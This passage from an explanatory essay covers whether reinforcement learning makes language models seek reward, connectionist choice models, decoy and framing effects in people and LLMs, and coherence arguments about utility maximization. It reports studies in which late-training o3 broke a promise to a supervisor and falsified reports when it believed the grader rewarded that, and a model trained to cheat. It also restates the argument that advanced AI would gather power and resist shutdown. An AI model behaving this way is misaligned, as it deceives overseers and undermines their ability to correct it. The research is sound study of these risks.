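2. Scores don't always match what the developers want. A set of tests may accept code that doesn't work, for example.
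3. A capable model can work out that something is scoring its output, and often what it checks for.
4. A model that does whatever it expects to score well will match a well-meaning model where the scores are right and beat it where they are wrong.
5. Training covers many kinds of task, and this one strategy works in all of them, so training strengthens it more than it strengthens any habit that suits a single task.

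The conclusion is that training tends to produce models that aim for reward, including when this conflicts with what the developers want.

Training on many kinds of task can favor a general strategy of seeking reward over habits suited to particular tasks. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates on a single kind of task. A habit suited to that task and the general strategy each have 1,000 opportunities to grow stronger. If the same updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each habit gets ten opportunities and the general strategy still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL* examines this effect in a mathematical toy model. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at first, enough variety in training can make it dominant by the end.

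The argument also holds only if this reasoning occurs at least occasionally, since training can't strengthen something that never happens. And it leaves out the drawbacks of thinking about the grader, which takes effort and can lead to wrong guesses. A model that just does the task well may therefore score higher when the scores are mostly accurate.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't single out reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that similar aims are at least comparably plausible. For instance, a model that wanted its developers to choose it for release would also have a reason to score well, but it might behave very differently after release.

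### Selection, representation and pursuit

"Reward-seeking" can refer to three claims that need different evidence. Selection means that training makes behaviour that scores well more common. Representation means that the network has internal states that stand for the reward or the process that assigns it. Pursuit means that the network chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded.

The three are separate in the pole balancer. Training selected for the pushes that kept the pole up, and the critic represented the danger of failure. But the system did not pursue reward, even though it descended directly from Klopf's theory. The element that chose the pushes used the critic's output only to learn, not to choose. If someone had switched off learning and then offered a reward for dropping the pole, the system would have gone on balancing it.

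Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, made a similar point about AI in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In the usual training methods, reward only changes the network's weights, and the network may never perceive it. For example, a robot might be trained with a reward for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin. As with the baby and the juice, training mostly strengthens processing about rubbish and bins, so the robot probably comes to care about those, if it cares about anything. If it later learns of a button that delivers reward directly, it may have a reason not to press it, because doing so would train the robot to press buttons and neglect the rubbish.

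Trained networks sometimes acquire the wrong aim in this way, as when the maze network headed for the corner instead of the cheese. Another network, trained on a game in which it was rewarded for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level, learned to run right even when the coin was somewhere else. Reward had selected this behavior, but the network was not pursuing reward, since running right no longer brought any.

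*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that traits can spread during training without affecting the reward. The researchers trained a simple simulated policy whose reward depended only on the hidden quality of its actions. They also gave the actions a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Training could not produce the trait if no action initially had it.

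They predicted the changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which gives the change in a trait's average as the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. Suppose a model writes ten answers, five right and five wrong, and four of the right ones and one of the wrong ones are long. If training doubles the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones, the share of long answers rises from 50 to 60 per cent (from 5 in 10 to 9 in 15), even though training did not reward length directly.

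The same thing happens under the reward-penalty rule, which changes the weight from every active sender, including those that did not contribute to the success. This hitchhiking therefore follows from the reward school's own mathematics. But the resulting network is more like what one would expect from PDP, a collection of tendencies with no single aim.

Turner's argument doesn't rule out networks that pursue reward. If thoughts about the grader often come just before high scores, training will strengthen those thoughts for the same reason it strengthens the robot's thoughts about rubbish. Turner doubts that this is the usual outcome. Researchers can measure whether it happens in language models, whose training data includes a great deal about how developers train them.

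### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards. If the model pursues high scores, its behaviour should change with those beliefs. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt doesn't work well, because models may suspect they are being tested. One model chose to follow the users' wishes because it expected graders to reward that.

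The researchers instead trained models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, the grader prefers Python code that builds a list in a compact expression, while users prefer an explicit loop. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the same model on each set, then had both copies write code. If the first copy used compact expressions 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed only users' preferences would show a gap in the opposite direction. The documents never describe AI models obeying the grader, so a model couldn't learn this behaviour by imitation.

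To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The researchers also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

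They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and changed little.

A further test involved honesty. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give the figures for how often it broke the promise:

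| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's, so the late version mostly broke its promise when it believed that its developers wanted honesty and its grader didn't. A similar pattern appeared in a test that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

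This is good evidence that the late version of o3 pursues reward. It is weaker evidence that training created the tendency, because the late version may also have been better at applying what it had read. The small gaps between other parties don't rule this out, since a model that is nearly indifferent between users and leadership would show a small gap however well it applied its new beliefs. The upward trend also varied between evaluations, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The method doesn't show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

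Studies of models' internal activity provide evidence about whether they represent the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Awareness of a grader doesn't by itself show that a model seeks reward. But when Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representation was helping it to score well.

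The o3 result comes closer than any other current evidence to Klopf's picture of a system that strives for reward, and it goes further than anything Barto, Sutton and Anderson built. The mechanism still looks partly like PDP, because the belief about the grader acts as one input among several and its influence depends on the situation. A model might think about graders in programming tasks, which resemble its training, but hardly at all in casual conversation.

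### Which kinds of training favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several AI companies and research groups, examines why particular traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested the framework on language models. It predicts that, with fixed computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

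If this is right, training could support either 1980s school, depending on how varied the tasks are. Narrow training would mostly produce separate habits, as in the PDP account, while varied training would favour something closer to Klopf's single drive. But the framework describes how often a trait occurs and doesn't establish what a model is aiming for. Many environments also reward thoroughness, so varied training could make a model more careful without making it care about its score. This doesn't settle how well such traits carry over to new situations.

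One study looked for reward-seeking in another model and did not find it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its training on rewards that a program can check. This was a student project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reward training need not produce reward-seeking. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, or the model may have been less able to reason about its grader. Because Olmo's training is so well documented, researchers could train several copies on more and less varied tasks, using the same amount of computing power for each, and measure the gap in each copy.

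## Preferences that form during the choice

The late version of o3 seems to have acquired a preference during training. A network can also develop a preference while choosing, and that preference may depend on which other options are available. Rumelhart and McClelland's volumes contain no theory of such preferences. The models that apply PDP principles to decision making date from the 1990s and 2000s, though McClelland helped build one of them.

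### Units that leak and compete

McClelland and the psychologist Marius Usher introduced the leaky competing accumulator in *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001) to explain quick judgements about what people see. Each option has a unit that gathers evidence for it, loses some of that evidence at every step and inhibits the other units. The update rule is

new Aᵢ = λAᵢ + (1 − λ)(Iᵢ − βΣAⱼ + noise)

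where Aᵢ is the activation of option i's unit, Iᵢ is its current input, and the sum covers the units of all the other options. The fraction of activation that a unit keeps is λ, and β is the strength of the inhibition. If the result is below zero, the unit's activation becomes zero.

Suppose λ is 0.94 and β is 0.5. Without noise, a unit at 0.6 with an input of 1.3 and rivals whose activations total 0.4 rises to 0.63. If its input then drops to zero and its rivals stay the same, it falls to 0.58. Because of the leak, the effect of any one input halves about every 11 steps, so recent inputs count most. Inhibition helps the leading unit stay ahead by suppressing the others. When it is time to choose, the most active unit wins.

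Usher and McClelland (2004), in *Loss Aversion and Inhibition in Dynamical Models of Multialternative Choice*, extended the model to options with several attributes, such as cars that differ in performance and economy. At each step the model attends to one randomly chosen attribute and compares every pair of options on it. Losses count for more than gains. An advantage of x adds z = ln(1 + x) to an option's input, while a disadvantage of the same size subtracts z + z². For example, an advantage of 0.7 adds 0.53, and a disadvantage of 0.7 subtracts 0.81. Every option also gets a constant input of 0.75, because otherwise losses would outweigh gains and keep the units inactive.

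### How a worse car helps a similar one

Car A scores 0.15 for performance and 0.85 for economy, and car B has the opposite scores. With only these two on offer, each unit's input averages 0.61 and the model chooses each car half the time. Car D scores 0.1 and 0.8, so it is slightly worse than A on both attributes. With D on offer as well, the inputs are:

| Car | Input when attending to performance | Input when attending to economy | Average |
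|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.01 | 1.33 | 0.66 |
| B | 1.84 | −0.81 | 0.51 |
| D | −0.17 | 1.20 | 0.51 |

A has two small advantages over D, so its average input rises. B has a large advantage over D in performance and a large disadvantage in economy, and the disadvantage counts for more, so B's average input falls. D has the same average input as B, but the model almost never chooses D because A's input is higher whichever attribute the model attends to. In Usher and McClelland's simulations with these scores, B's share of choices fell from half to 36 per cent, and A received nearly all the rest.

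Psychologists call this the attraction effect and the added option a decoy. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes an early experiment in which 93 people chose between pairs of products such as cars, restaurants and beers, then chose again two weeks later with a decoy added. The share of choices that went to the option that was better than the decoy rose by nine percentage points.

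The leak matters when the added car is similar to A and just as good. These two cars then take choices from each other, which helps B. Both rise when the model attends to economy. B rises when the model attends to performance, and it leads whenever performance has had most of the recent attention. In one simulation, B's share was 38 per cent. When Usher and McClelland almost removed the leak by setting λ to 0.999, the ups and downs averaged out and B's share fell to 12 per cent, the reverse of what people do.

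### Why random errors can't explain it

The attraction effect violates regularity, the rule that adding an option can't increase an existing option's share of choices. Economists often describe choices with random utility models, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random error and the person picks the option with the highest total. These models imply regularity, as Natenzon (2016) proves in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*. Whenever A beats both B and D, it also beats B, so it can't win more often against two rivals than against one. If A wins half the time against B alone, no amount of random error can raise its share to 64 per cent when D is added.

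The similarity effect, in which a similar and equally good car takes choices from A, is consistent with this rule but breaks the stricter rule that a new option should leave the relative odds of the old ones unchanged. A random utility model can account for the effect if the errors of similar options are correlated.

The accumulator can violate regularity because A's input depends on which other cars are present. A comparison rule that Usher and McClelland chose gives A its advantage before the units compete, and the competition turns that advantage into choices. So the model shows that a PDP-style network can produce the effect, but not that settling alone produces it.

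The main rival, multialternative decision field theory, attributes the effect to the competition itself. It appeared in 2001 and also has leaky units and randomly switching attention. But it has no loss aversion, its inhibition is stronger between similar options, and its activations can fall below zero. A poor option's activation soon becomes negative. Since a negative activation multiplied by a negative weight is positive, the option's unit then excites its rivals, especially the similar one. The decoy therefore raises A's activation, whereas in Usher and McClelland's model it mainly lowers B's.

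Usher and McClelland are sympathetic to the idea that loss aversion might emerge from competition, since much of McClelland's earlier work looked for effects of that kind. They kept loss aversion as an assumption partly because of results like those from an experiment with mugs and chocolate bars. When people were offered a choice between the two, 56 per cent took the mug and 44 per cent took the chocolate, but 90 per cent of people who already had one of them kept it. Inhibition based on similarity can't explain this, because the similarity between the mug and the chocolate is the same in both directions.

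The theories also make different predictions about a car halfway between A and B. In Usher and McClelland's model, the car's share of choices grows from 33 to 42 per cent as A and B move further away from it. In decision field theory, its advantage should shrink because inhibition weakens with distance.

### Reasons that shift towards the verdict

In both theories, the scores for performance and economy stay the same throughout the choice. In a settling network, by contrast, a reason and the decision it favors should support each other, and both can change before the network is stable. In McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 reading model, words likewise support the letters that support them.

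Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, looked for this in people by asking students to judge a libel case. A company called Quest had gone bankrupt after an investor, Jack Smith, posted a warning about it on the internet. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't. Before hearing about the case, the students had rated similar arguments in unrelated settings on a scale from −5 to 5.

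Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Although the case was evenly balanced, three-quarters of the students gave one of the two highest confidence ratings. On a scale where positive numbers favour Quest, students who later decided for Quest averaged 0.37 before reading the case, and those who later decided for Smith averaged −0.20. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, and opinions had moved towards the verdict on all six points. Students who liked the newspaper comparison at first had a weak tendency to like the telephone comparison too, but after the verdict those who liked one tended to reject the other.

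The shift in ratings might come from people justifying a verdict they have already reached. To check, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students that another judge's ruling was on its way, and asked them to rate the arguments while they waited. Their ratings had already shifted. But these students had just said which side they were leaning towards, which may have prompted them to adjust their ratings to match. The main analysis also left out six students who later changed sides.

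In a further experiment, 32 students read that Smith had a record of harming and libelling companies, and another 32 read that he had a record of constructive criticism. In the first group 78 per cent decided for Quest, compared with 28 per cent in the second. Opinions on the other points shifted too. Some of this may be ordinary inference, since a history of libel is a fair reason to doubt Smith's warning. A shift in opinion about how much the internet resembles a newspaper would be harder to justify, because Smith's character has no bearing on it. The difference on that point was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

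In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) asked 80 students to rate features of jobs and then choose between two offers. Splendor had a short commute and a private office, but paid less and gave little holiday. Bonnie's Best was the reverse. The researchers also varied which job was in a fun part of town and which was in a dull industrial area. When Splendor had the better location, 92 per cent chose it, and when it had the worse one, 72 per cent chose Bonnie's Best. Overall, students came to rate the features of the job they chose more favourably than before, and those of the other job less favourably, even though a job's location is no reason to care more or less about having a private office.

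The second experiment, with another 80 students, left out the location. The students learned that a takeover might cancel one of the jobs, so they should put off deciding. This time they rated the features before stating any leaning, which removes the problem in the libel study. On a scale where negative numbers favour Bonnie's Best, the ratings of students who eventually chose it moved from −0.07 to −0.22 while they waited, and to −0.27 after they decided. The ratings of those who chose Splendor hardly moved, from 0.06 to 0.07 and then 0.11. So only one of the two groups provides evidence that preferences shift before a decision. The shifts were also smaller than in the libel case, and Simon and colleagues report no reversals of preference.

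These results still favour a settling network over the accumulator and decision field theory, because neither of those models lets a choice change the value of a feature. The prediction follows from the kind of network the PDP group described, but psychologists derived it later.

### Goals that change during deliberation

The philosophers Paul Thagard and Elijah Millgram proposed in the mid-1990s that deliberation also changes goals. Their computer model, DECO, has a unit for each action and each goal. An excitatory connection joins an action to any goal it helps to achieve, and an inhibitory connection joins two things that are hard to combine. All these connections work in both directions. Goals that a person values for their own sake receive extra input from a unit that is always on. Once the network settles, the actions and goals with activations above zero make up the plan.

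One example is a decision theorist with a job offer from Harvard. He wants to advance science, keep his family happy and be happy himself. Moving would bring prestige, money, excitement and a better intellectual environment, while staying would be more comfortable for him and his family. The network settles on moving. The goal of his own comfort ends up with low activation because it conflicts with excitement, which moving supports. But if he values comfort for its own sake, the network settles on staying.

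A goal can also gain priority because it suits what a person already does. Someone who runs every day may decide to enter a marathon because they already enjoy the training, which is normally a means to the race.

Ordinary decision theory can handle the Harvard example, because the man's comfort was only a means to happiness, and people often drop one means when they find a better one. Thagard and Millgram make the bolder claim that even goals a person values for their own sake can gain or lose priority this way. The job experiments offer limited support for this, since students changed their ratings of how important some features were, but few people value a feature like a short commute for its own sake. DECO changes only activations, not connections, so a goal that loses out in one decision starts the next with its old priority. Thagard and Millgram set those connections by hand. They also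 gave each goal its own unit, so the model doesn't use distributed representations in the PDP sense.

### Reversals without changing preferences

The human evidence for the attraction effect is weaker than the number of theories about it suggests. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the effect mostly depends on describing every attribute with a number. It usually disappeared when people tasted a drink, or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of a score for its quality. Howes and colleagues note that the effect also weakens when the attributes are described more fully or when the two main options differ more in expected value. *The effect of expected value on attraction effect preference reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2017) examined the second condition. These findings suggest that decoys matter most when people have little else to base a choice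 on. The coherence experiments don't use decoys, so they don't depend on this effect.

Howes and colleagues also dispute what the effect means when it occurs. They show that someone with fixed preferences who wants the highest expected value can still reverse a choice when a decoy appears, if their estimates of value are noisy.

To see why, suppose a person is choosing among A, B and a decoy, D. Each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and the person can't tell what any of them is worth, so each has an expected value of 50. If the person can see that A is better than D, A's expected value rises to about 67, because an option that beats another is less likely to be a poor one. B's stays at 50. The comparison with D is therefore information about A, and someone who ignored it would do worse on average.

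Their full model chooses between gambles by combining a noisy calculation of each gamble's value with noisy observations of which gamble has the higher probability and which has the higher prize. In the experiment they set out to explain, people might choose between an 83 per cent chance of $12 and a 67 per cent chance of $15, with a third gamble added as a decoy. The decoy could be a 78 per cent chance of $10, which is clearly worse than the first gamble, or a 62 per cent chance of $13, which is clearly worse than the second. In about 20 per cent of pairs of problems that differed only in the decoy, people switched to whichever gamble was clearly better than the decoy. The model reproduces this, and it earns more than a version that uses only the calculation.

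So an attraction effect doesn't show that a person or an AI system lacks stable preferences. If the reversals come from noisy estimates, they should shrink as the estimates become more accurate, whereas reversals caused by loss aversion should remain even when someone knows exactly what each option offers.

### How language models respond to the way a choice is presented

The usual decoy test compares how often someone picks one option from a pair with how often they pick it when a third option is added. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) applied this design to language models. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, made a similar comparison in nearly 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option in a list. The tasks had right answers, such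 as identifying which of 77 requests a bank customer was making, so the comparison tested Jev's consistency rather than its preferences.

Every added option changed the odds between the right answer and the strongest wrong answer, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 in the two main sets of tasks, after allowing for random variation. Rajput and colleagues found a similarity effect, in which an option similar to the wrong answer took probability from it. They found no attraction effect, in which the similar option would have strengthened the wrong answer. But attraction requires a decoy clearly worse than the option it resembles, and a similar label isn't necessarily worse.

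Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option made its scores almost independent of the rest of the list, but also made it choose the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. As in Howes and colleagues' model, comparing the options made the answer depend on the list but also provided useful information.

The order of the options also affects the choice. In Jev, a similar option had a larger effect when it came first in the list, which is unsurprising in a language model that reads from left to right. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models as shopping agents in more than 80,000 trials. In 14 of them, a higher customer rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points. People respond less strongly to ratings, but the models' response is consistent with a stable preference for well-rated products. Two models, Claude 3.5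 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, responded so strongly to the order of the products that better ratings could not overcome it. Choosing by order is harder to justify than choosing by rating, unless a shop lists its better products first.

Some changes of wording give a model a good reason to choose differently. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model chose the premium version of a product more often when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one had the largest effect, raising premium choices by 248 per cent. But a treat serves a different purpose, so someone with fixed preferences might well spend more on one. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account is a weaker reason to choose differently, and it raised premium choices by only 36 per cent.

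Framing is a stricter test because the outcomes stay the same. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models choices such as how to respond to an outbreak that threatens 600 people. In the gain version, the safe option saves 200 people for certain, and the risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The loss version describes the same safe option as 400 people dying for certain. All six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick chose it 84 per cent of the time under gain wording and 5 per cent under loss wording. If the model understood both versions the same way, no fixed ranking of the outcomes can explain that difference.

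The models could also read up to four cards with further details before choosing. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so GPT-4.1 may have chosen the safe option for those reasons rather than because the wording affected it less.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) shows that a model's choices can hide the effect of framing. On one problem, the model Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 trials, whether the wording was about gains or losses. Yet loss wording lowered the probability it gave to the risky option by an average of about 11 points. Loss wording usually makes people more willing to gamble, so framing affected Jev in the opposite direction.

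Chandramouli and Gernand tested older models and had them answer directly, with Gemini's reasoning step switched off. They cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which framing affected conversational models but not reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That fits the view that some reversals come from poor estimates, since a model that first works out that 400 deaths leave 200 survivors has the same facts under either wording.

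## Whether trained networks maximize a utility function

Llama 4 Maverick's reversal when the options were worded as losses is hard to reconcile with any fixed ranking of outcomes. Some AI safety researchers still expect more capable systems to lose such inconsistencies and choose as if they were maximizing a utility function. Their argument starts from a theorem about preferences that predates PDP by about four decades and isn't about neural networks.

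### Four conditions and a money pump

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that compares lotteries, each of which is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A utility function describes the agent if the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. According to the theorem, some utility function describes the agent if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

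- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and the same holds for other odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

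These conditions make it possible to measure preferences numerically. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice. If we set the utility of tea at 1 and juice at 0, we can find the utility of coffee by varying the odds of a gamble between tea and juice until the person finds it exactly as good as coffee. If that happens at a 70 per cent chance of tea, coffee has a utility of 0.7. We can then predict other choices. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of coffee and a 40 per cent chance of tea has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82, so the person should prefer it to a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of tea and a 20 per cent chance of juice, which has an expected utility of 0.8.

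Philosophers use money pumps to argue that violating the theorem's conditions harms an agent, a claim that doesn't follow from the theorem itself. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and is holding a glass of juice. They will pay a penny to swap the juice for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for juice. They end up with the drink they started with and three pence less, and would make the same trades again.

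### The argument about capable agents

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out how AI safety researchers have used such cases. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument then runs:

1. An agent that no utility function describes is liable to follow dominated strategies, such as paying three pence for a drink it already had.
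2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So some utility function will describe sufficiently advanced AI systems.
4. Such systems are likely to pursue goals, to gather power and resources as a means to them, and to resist people who try to shut them down or change their goals.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that the last step doesn't follow, because a utility function can describe any behaviour. A robot that constantly twitches maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does, and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about any agent whose past behaviour we can observe. The person swapping drinks, for example, maximizes a function that values repeating the same cycle of swaps.

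*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but replies that it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes this connection as a force. An agent that already cares about money and drinks has a reason to fix the preferences that cost it pennies, and each fix makes it pursue what it wants more consistently. The twitching robot has no such losses and so lacks this reason to change. If Grace is right, the force acts on systems that already pursue outcomes to some extent, including the agents that companies now train to finish tasks.

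Shah's objection also depends on assigning utility to whole histories. If utility depends only on the drink and the money a person ends up with, no utility function fits the person who pays to trade drinks in a circle. Knowing what a system would have done in situations that never arose rules out more functions. The claim that networks maximize utility can therefore be tested only after someone specifies what kind of outcome the function ranks.

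### Preferences with gaps

Thornley himself objects to the first step. He checked the theorems that researchers had cited and found that none of them proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Some betting arguments are, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley thinks completeness is the condition a capable agent could most easily do without. Suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If it doesn't, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so no utility function describes it.

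A money pump for gaps in preferences does exist. Suppose you are offered the egg with a dollar, and if you decline, you choose between the album and the egg alone. You may decline, because you don't prefer the egg with a dollar to the album. You may then take the egg alone, because you don't prefer the album to it, and end up a dollar worse off than if you had accepted the first offer.

But your preferences didn't force you to do this. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. After refusing the egg with a dollar, you would take the album. He also shows that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee its later choices. Such an agent refuses the first option only if at least one of the two later options is no worse. If the policy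 ruled out one of them for being worse than the refused option, and the other was worse still, then both would be worse than the refused option, and the agent would not have refused it.

In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for completeness and the other three conditions, but the pumps for those three assume completeness. If the pump for completeness fails, the others don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

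Some readers replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Others asked for an example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences, and one suggestion was a system that always takes a default action when a situation is unlike its training. In a more substantial reply later in 2023, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often do better by committing in advance. In a simplified example, a coin toss gives you either the egg or the album, and you can then swap it for the other one plus a dollar. Because of the gap, you might keep whatever you have. Committing beforehand to swap would still give you an even chance of each, plus a dollar. You would then behave like someone who is indifferent between the egg and the album.

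This shows that an agent that plans ahead has a reason to close some of its gaps, but not that it must close all of them or that training would lead it to. The first step therefore supports, at most, a pressure towards consistency, which is strongest where inconsistency leads to worse results and the agent, or whoever trains it, can see that it does.

### The connectionist counterargument

PDP suggests a different reason to doubt that a trained network will maximize a utility function. Written out as premises, the argument is:

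1. A network's behaviour comes from many graded influences, and no separate part of it stores a ranking of outcomes.
2. Its goals are patterns of activity that the context helps to produce, so they change with the context.
3. Its answers are local optima, which depend on where it started.
4. If one utility function governed its behaviour, the same ranking would hold in every context and from every starting point.
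5. So no single utility function governs its behaviour.

Nobody in the PDP group made this argument. Rumelhart and colleagues stated the claim about local optima, but only for settling networks. The premise about context is partly an inference from their models, and the conclusion is a later interpretation.

The premise about graded influences is true but gives little support to the argument, because calculating an expected utility also means adding up graded influences. Suppose an action could lead to three outcomes with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and their utilities are 10, 0 and 4. The expected utility is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. A PDP unit computes this sum if the sending units' activations are the probabilities and the weights are the utilities. A second action, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the same outcomes, gets a net input of 3.4. If the units for the two actions inhibit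 each other, as the moves do in the noughts-and-crosses network, the action with the higher expected utility wins.

Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989 that a layered network with enough hidden units can approximate practically any function from inputs to outputs. That includes the function from situations to actions that a utility maximizer would follow, as well as many that are just collections of unrelated habits. The architecture allows either kind, so what a network does depends on which function it learns in training.

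The premise about context is weak because a fixed goal also produces different behaviour when the facts differ. A commuter who always wants to stay dry may carry an umbrella only when rain is forecast. The point about local optima is also weak, since transformers don't compute by settling into a stable state, and a maximizer can search badly. For example, a chess program that misses a winning move may still rank positions the same way in every game.

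The theory still gives reason to expect that small weight changes, made on varied material, will tend to leave a network with many partly independent influences on its behaviour, unless the training rewards consistency across situations. Late versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader in many coding tests, which suggests that reinforcement learning can push a network towards such consistency.

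### Maximizing goodness and maximizing outcomes

The word "maximize" applies to networks in more than one sense. A settling network raises its goodness, which ranks only the network's own states. A utility maximizer chooses the action, a, with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The network that multiplied probabilities by utilities maximizes expected utility, and there is no goodness for it to climb.

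During training, backpropagation reduces another quantity, the network's error. The trained network need not try to reduce that error, just as the pole balancer didn't pursue reward. Finding out what a network would choose to bring about therefore requires evidence about its choices. A proof that some energy falls as the network runs, or that a training method lowers the error, does not provide that evidence.

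### Fitting utilities to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected such evidence on a large scale. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and tested 23 models. They described two outcomes at a time, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and required the answer "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order. By default, their method uses roughly 9,000 of the about 125,000 possible pairs, concentrating on pairs whose answers are hard to predict.

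They assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around an average, μ, with a variance of σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the fraction into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. A program adjusts the averages and variances until they match the observed choices as well as possible. The test is whether they also predict choices that the program hasn't seen.

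For GPT-4o they did so 92.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random, according to a later version of the paper by Mazeika and colleagues. The fit tended to be better for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one with the drinks.

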